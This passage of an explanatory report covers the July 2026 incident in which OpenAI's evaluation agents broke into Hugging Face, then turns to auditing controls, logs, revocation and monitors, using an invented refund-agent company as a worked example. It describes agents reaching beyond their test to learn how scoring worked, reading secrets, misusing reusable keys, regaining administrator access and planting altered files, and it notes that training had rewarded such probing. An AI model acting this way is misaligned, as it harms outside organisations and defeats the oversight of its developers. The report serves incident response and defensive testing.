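The victim's evidence also gave an incomplete picture of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its actions, as the previous section explained, but here hundreds of agents also worked on that same goal, which supports the conclusion.

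Another clue is that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were ones no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up only 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and some may be impossible. OpenAI also reviewed the training and found cases in which models had received rewards for probing systems outside their task. This behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Investigators may therefore have to begin the timeline of a control incident in the training records, months before the first alert.

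METR called for independent investigations to trace such causes, according to The Decoder. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own team spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the company's response or remedies. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

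### Credentials that reached too far

Several credentials at Hugging Face gave the agents much more access than any one task needed. noze singles out a shared service account. Because of a configuration error, anyone who obtained its credential gained administrator rights over several groups of servers.

Tailscale, whose software connects Hugging Face's computers in a private network, adds that the agents read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding machines to the network, and Tailscale says the agents used it to add 181. noze also reports 181, but as the number of machines the agents could reach. Either way, the key should have expired after one use.

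Tailscale recommends having a separate program add the credential to each request, as the invented company does with its refund key. Tailscale sells such a program.

The agents also found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The users had exposed them before the attack, and each credential allowed its holder to add or change files. A site can limit this kind of damage by searching public files for its own credentials and cancelling any it finds.

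At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the software service that the agents misused, so it was impossible to tell from the credential which agent had acted.

Keys that can issue new credentials are the most dangerous, because a thief who has one can replace any credential that responders revoke. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found key material left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access to the service. Responders should therefore replace the issuing keys before the credentials that depend on them, and search shared storage for copies. At the invented company, the issuing key is the one used by the small program that creates a credential for each ticket.

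### Records that were missing or went unread

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority while the attack was running, as noze explains. The further extracts from the *Anatomy* in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* give one reason. Most of the agents' actions failed, and the few that succeeded were hard to find among them. The busiest day was also a Saturday. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

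OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had focused it on employees' use of coding agents instead of research workloads such as these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

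Even the combined records have gaps. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, but the true number may be higher. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity.

### "No evidence of" and "evidence of no"

Companies often announce that they have found no evidence of some harm. This may mean that they checked a complete record and the harm did not occur, or only that nobody found a sign of it. To establish that the harm did not occur, investigators need a record that would have shown it if it had.

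Hugging Face made both kinds of statement on July 16. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but it had verified that its published software was clean. According to noze, the later *Anatomy* reported that this software matched its expected hashes. The match is positive evidence that the software was clean, provided the agents could not also change the list of hashes.

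Each finding also covers only what investigators checked. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a company can truthfully report that no unauthorised package was released even if an intruder had the power to change its code. The agents had that power. noze's summary says a review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). But OpenAI reports that agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was later deleted without becoming part of the product. Both accounts can be true if the review described only what remained.

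Network records ruled out bulk copying from one internal database, according to noze, but that finding does not cover anything else the agents reached. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

The accounts also differ on customers' data. According to the extract quoted in skybrian-links, the agents accessed five datasets that held solutions to security tests. The version in Schneier on Security says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to such tests. The second wording is better because it shows that Hugging Face inferred what the datasets contained.

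In one example from OpenAI's report, agents planted an altered file in a store that other evaluation jobs used. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it. A complete log of downloads from the store would settle the question, but the report does not say whether OpenAI has one.

Suppose staff at the invented company want to know whether the agent also disclosed other shops' information on the night of the 35 refunds. They read 100 of the day's 10,000 tickets, chosen at random, and find nothing. If 50 tickets had leaked something, there would still be a 61% chance of missing them all. Staff would have to read about 600 tickets for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the retrieval log records the owner of every passage the software fetched, a program can check all 10,000 tickets. If no passage belonged to another shop, staff can say that retrieval exposed no other shop's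 tickets that day.

### How the public account changed

As the companies found new evidence, their public account became more specific:

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An autonomous agent system from an unknown source had entered Hugging Face | Hugging Face's first analysis of the recorded actions |
| July 21 | The agents belonged to OpenAI | Credentials, a server name and a storage account that both companies had found |
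| July 27 | The agents had taken about 17,600 actions and accessed five customer datasets | The agents' logs, matched with the platform's |
| August 5 | The first warnings dated from May | OpenAI's internal records |
| August 26 | About 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn about the scoring | The agents' messages and transcripts |

On July 20, the day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that AI had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but could not identify whose AI it was. Hugging Face also said in its first notice that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

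Publishing before the investigation was complete let users replace their access credentials at once, as Hugging Face advised, and made OpenAI aware of an intrusion it could ask about. A company that publishes early should say which findings are provisional and what it is still checking, so that a later correction doesn't look like an admission of a cover-up.

### Stopping in time and restarting safely

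OpenAI's alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies fail-safe defaults to incident response. The rule would disrupt the invented company little, because a half-hour pause in automatic refunds delays about five of the day's 240.

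Stopping the model completely took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down every job using this family of research models and locked away the weights. It found one more version in use and shut that version down on July 29. A register of copies, like the one the invented company keeps for its checkpoints, would make such a search faster.

After the failed restart in early July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, rebuilt the compromised systems and removed the shared software service from the test environment. It now approves the restart of each kind of work separately, with monitoring, a review and limits on network access. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, closed the flaws that had let the agents in and began replacing credentials beyond those it knew were stolen.

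### Help for laboratories and help for victims

The October practices can seem to serve laboratories more than the companies their agents might attack. The agencies wrote them mainly for developers and evaluators, who decide whether to follow them. On July 16, Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it and which model would help it read the logs. The practices include setting up channels at laboratories for affected outsiders to report incidents, but a victim can use one only if it knows which laboratory to contact, and Hugging Face did not know this.

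It still makes sense to start with the laboratories, because Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access to its own network, but only OpenAI could stop the tests that were producing them. A laboratory that follows the advice on containment protects potential victims it doesn't know about. Victims can also use NIST's existing general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which the new practices build on.

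Some of the most specific advice for victims has come from companies with a commercial interest. Tailscale recommends the kind of product it sells, and noze offers support to companies under attack. That is a reason to check their claims that better tools or preparation would have changed the outcome. But some of their advice takes little effort. noze suggests that a company list every account with full administrator rights and ask why each one has them. The invented company could do this in an afternoon, before any incident.

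## Testing whether the limits and the records work

A list of administrator accounts shows what access a company meant to give, so someone has to test what access actually works, preferably someone who didn't set up the controls. An auditor could run these six tests at the invented company, using two test shops the company owns so that no customer's data or money is at risk.

| Test | What passing looks like |
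|---|---|
| Compare the permissions granted with those used in a month | The company removes each unused permission, or a named person records why it stays |
| Attempt forbidden actions | Every attempt fails, and the log shows it, with the rule that blocked it, within a minute |
| Plant a harmless marked event | Someone who has only the payment number reconstructs the event from the logs within an hour |
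| Revoke the agent's credentials | Every service refuses the agent within five minutes |
| Restore the previous model | The signature and hash match, the model passes its old tests, and the loading software rejects an altered copy |
| Set off an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | A person responds within an hour |

The last test comes from a readiness guide that SANS, an American security training company, wrote after the July 2026 intrusion. During that intrusion, alerts went off over a weekend but never reached anyone on call.

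### Permissions and refusals

The auditor can start by listing every permission that the agent, the training jobs and the staff accounts hold, then marking the ones that appear in a month of logs. Unused permissions are candidates for removal. The auditor should also look for logged actions that no listed permission allows, because they mean that the list is incomplete or that something bypassed the checks.

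A month is too short to show every permission a company needs. Staff may restore a backup only once a year, so they can request that permission when they need it instead of holding it permanently. A permission used every day can still be too broad. If the agent reads one account per ticket with a credential that opens all 40,000, the excess access won't appear in a list of permission names. For a quicker check, SANS suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long staff take to say what it did in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

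For the second test, the auditor uses a credential for the first test shop to request the second shop's account, a refund of $51, an email to an address not on the account, and a tool not on the approved list. The auditor should send these requests straight to the checking program, which is the control under test. If the auditor asks the agent instead, the model may decline, and the request would never reach that program.

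The auditor also needs to send a request that should succeed, such as a $1 refund to the first shop. Otherwise a broken refund tool would pass. Finally, engineers can switch off the checking program in a copy of the system. Refunds should then stop. If they continue, the company has not followed fail-safe defaults.

### Reconstruction, revocation and restoration

To test the records, one employee arranges a $1 refund to a test shop, puts a unique reference in the ticket, and seals a written note of what happened. Starting with only the payment number, and without asking anyone for help, a colleague must correctly identify the ticket, the documents the agent read, the model version and the rule that allowed the payment. The company should repeat the test with an event from five weeks ago, because it deletes most text after 30 days and needs to know whether the remaining records are enough.

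Revocation time is measured from the order to revoke access until the last service refuses a harmless test request. At its usual rate, the agent can make about 56 more tool calls for each extra minute this takes. The refund cap limits the cost to $1,000 an hour, but a forgotten connection could stay open for days. SANS asks when a company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". The difference matters because a company can miss a credential, as Grafana Labs did.

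Engineers should restore the old model on a separate machine, verify its signature, compare its hash with the checkpoint record and rerun the tests it passed before release. They should then change one byte in a spare copy and try to load it. If the software loads the altered copy, the signature check isn't working. The live system should also refuse the old version until somebody approves it again.

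### What the October 2026 practices ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems try to defeat controls before anyone relies on them. They would use AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. Agents under test broke into real organisations over the summer, which illustrates the risk.

The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company that practises only detection and response may be able to stop an agent but have nobody authorised to restart it or call an affected customer. The agencies also advise agreeing on severity criteria beforehand, so that staff don't argue about them during an incident.

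Their fourth practice is to validate and secure monitors. The operator tests whether each monitor raises an alert when it should, and prevents agents and intruders from switching it off or altering its input. The invented company needs both because its staff can't otherwise tell a broken monitor from one that has nothing to report. The company can send one marked event through the system every hour and alert staff if the monitor does not report it.

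According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the federal agencies' guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly this, because their tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want outside auditors to assess the controls. Some critics question why developers choose these auditors from a small group of non-profits and research organisations instead of using established security firms.

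### How much a monitor test can prove

If a monitor catches all 20 suspicious events in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The test would need about 300 suspicious events without a miss to lower that limit to 1%.

Even a test with 300 events is weak evidence if the events don't resemble real misuse. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful test attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. With ten bad tickets a day, a monitor at the invented company would miss one every 50 days at the lower rate and more than two a day at the higher one. A supplier that quotes a single miss rate should also explain where its test cases came from.

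*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover all of the developer's internal uses of agents, would detect an agent running out of control, and can themselves be trusted. Coverage was a weak point at OpenAI before the July intrusion. Trust is harder to establish when a developer builds the monitor from its own model, because the monitor may share the agent's faults.

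No standard test exists yet. In a NIST report published in March, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) described validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment as still "nascent". In December, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautioned that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Published exercises and readiness guides

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists updating NIST's general incident response guide as future work.

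Andrea Brennen presented a 60-minute role-play from IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system while the cause of a failure is being found, which can take weeks. At the invented company, staff could issue refunds by hand. The usual 240 a day would take 12 hours at three minutes each, so the plan needs to name at least two clerks who can do it.

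In the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Saul advises companies to include machine-learning engineers in exercises. These engineers know how a model was built but may never have taken part in an incident response.

A role-play tests people's decisions but not the systems that carry them out. Participants can say "we revoke the credentials" without finding out whether the revocation works. The invented company should therefore run the role-play and the revocation test on the same day, and use the measured revocation time in the scenario. It could also add a second emergency, such as a supplier reporting a malicious package, since SANS asks whether a team has practised two serious incidents in one week.

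The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts systems by whether operators can observe them and whether they can control them. An operator who can control a system but not observe it tends to shut down too much, as the invented company did when it had an alert but no way to trace the cause. The guide's imagined incidents include an agent that acts wrongly, a model fine-tuned on mislabelled data and a contaminated document store. The invented company could use all three as drills, although the guide is a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures for later.

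SANS also recommends canaries, which are decoy files or credentials that no legitimate program should need to access. It predicts that a fast-moving agent would trigger one within the first hour, while a careful human intruder might avoid it. This prediction is not based on measurements, and SANS sells courses on the skills it recommends. But a decoy customer account costs the invented company almost nothing, and any attempt to open it should trigger an alert.

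### How organisations do in practice

When CISA responded to an intrusion at an American federal agency, it found that the agency had been slow to fix known flaws, had never tested its response plan and did not continuously review its alerts. This was an ordinary computer intrusion, but the same failings would weaken an AI agent's defences.

CISA has also staged attacks on organisations to test them. In August 2026, it described two such tests, which had very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). According to Executive Gov, CISA concluded that processes, communication and organisational structure mattered as much as tools for catching a breach early. CISA has no product to sell, but two organisations are too few to establish what is typical.

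Broader figures don't directly test whether limits and records work. IQT and BNH.AI, a law firm that advised companies on AI, analysed 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen reports that 95% involved no attacker. Most of these incidents predate today's agents, and successful secret attacks rarely reach the news, so the true share of attacks could be higher. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese companies had prepared emergency procedures for security incidents. The institute gives neither the percentage nor the sample size, and the survey covered information security in general.

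None of these sources measures how many organisations have unknown agents, shared credentials or missing logs. James Perry of CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as "often unlogged" in NIST's workshop abstracts, but he gives no figure there, and CrowdStrike sells incident response. Sean McGregor, who runs a public database of AI incidents, warns in the same abstracts that isolated incidents are weak evidence of how likely a failure is to recur.

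A company can at least measure itself:

- To find unknown agents, it compares its register with every identity that called a model last month, including those on its providers' bills.
- To find shared credentials, it counts the credentials that more than one program or person used.
- To find missing logs, it picks 100 refunds at random from the bank's records and looks for a complete trace of each. If it finds all 100, the share without one is probably below 3%.

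### Passing a checklist with an unsafe system

A checklist usually covers only whether a control exists. The invented company could truthfully answer that it has a log for refusals, an on-call rota and a way to revoke credentials, even if the refusals never reach the log and the rota lists someone who left in March. The Japan AI Safety Institute counts an organisation as ready only when its functions are operating, whatever formal structures it has set up.

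Controls that work separately can also fail when used together. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. At the invented company, the detector might flag a bad refund within a minute, and revoking the agent's access might take four minutes. But if the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday, the agent keeps its access all weekend.

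A checklist also covers only the agents on the register, so it misses any agent that an employee connected without telling anyone. Checklists still help staff remember routine work, and auditors can use them to compare companies. Auditors can learn more from a checklist by asking for the date and result of the last live test beside each answer.

### The invented company's scorecard

Suppose the invented company runs the six tests for the first time.

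| Test | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 23 of 64 unused; staff removed 17 and recorded reasons for 6 | Yes |
| Forbidden actions | The checking program blocked all four; the log showed three | No |
| Marked event | Reconstructed in 35 minutes; the five-week-old event took 50 | Yes |
| Revocation | The account and refund tools refused within four minutes; the email tool took nine hours | No |
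| Restoration | The old model loaded correctly; the software rejected the altered copy | Yes |
| Saturday alert | A person responded in 12 minutes | Yes |

The log was missing the attempt to open the second shop's account. A recent update had renamed a field, and the logging program discarded entries it did not recognise. The limit still worked, so no customer's data was exposed, but the fault would have hidden anyone trying to get into other accounts. Staff would have seen zero attempts on their screens even if there had been forty a day, and they might not have been warned until one succeeded.

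The email tool checked the agent's credential only when it opened a connection, and it then kept the connection open. In a real incident, staff would have recorded the agent as shut down after four minutes. At its usual rate of about one email per ticket, the agent could have sent another 3,750 emails before the connection closed. Staff would not have known that the incident was still going on, and investigators who trusted the recorded shutdown time would have left those emails out of their count of the damage.

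An attacker needs only one weakness that works, so passing four of the six tests doesn't make the system safe. The company should fix both faults and repeat all six tests, because the update that broke the log was unrelated to permissions and nobody expected it to affect them.
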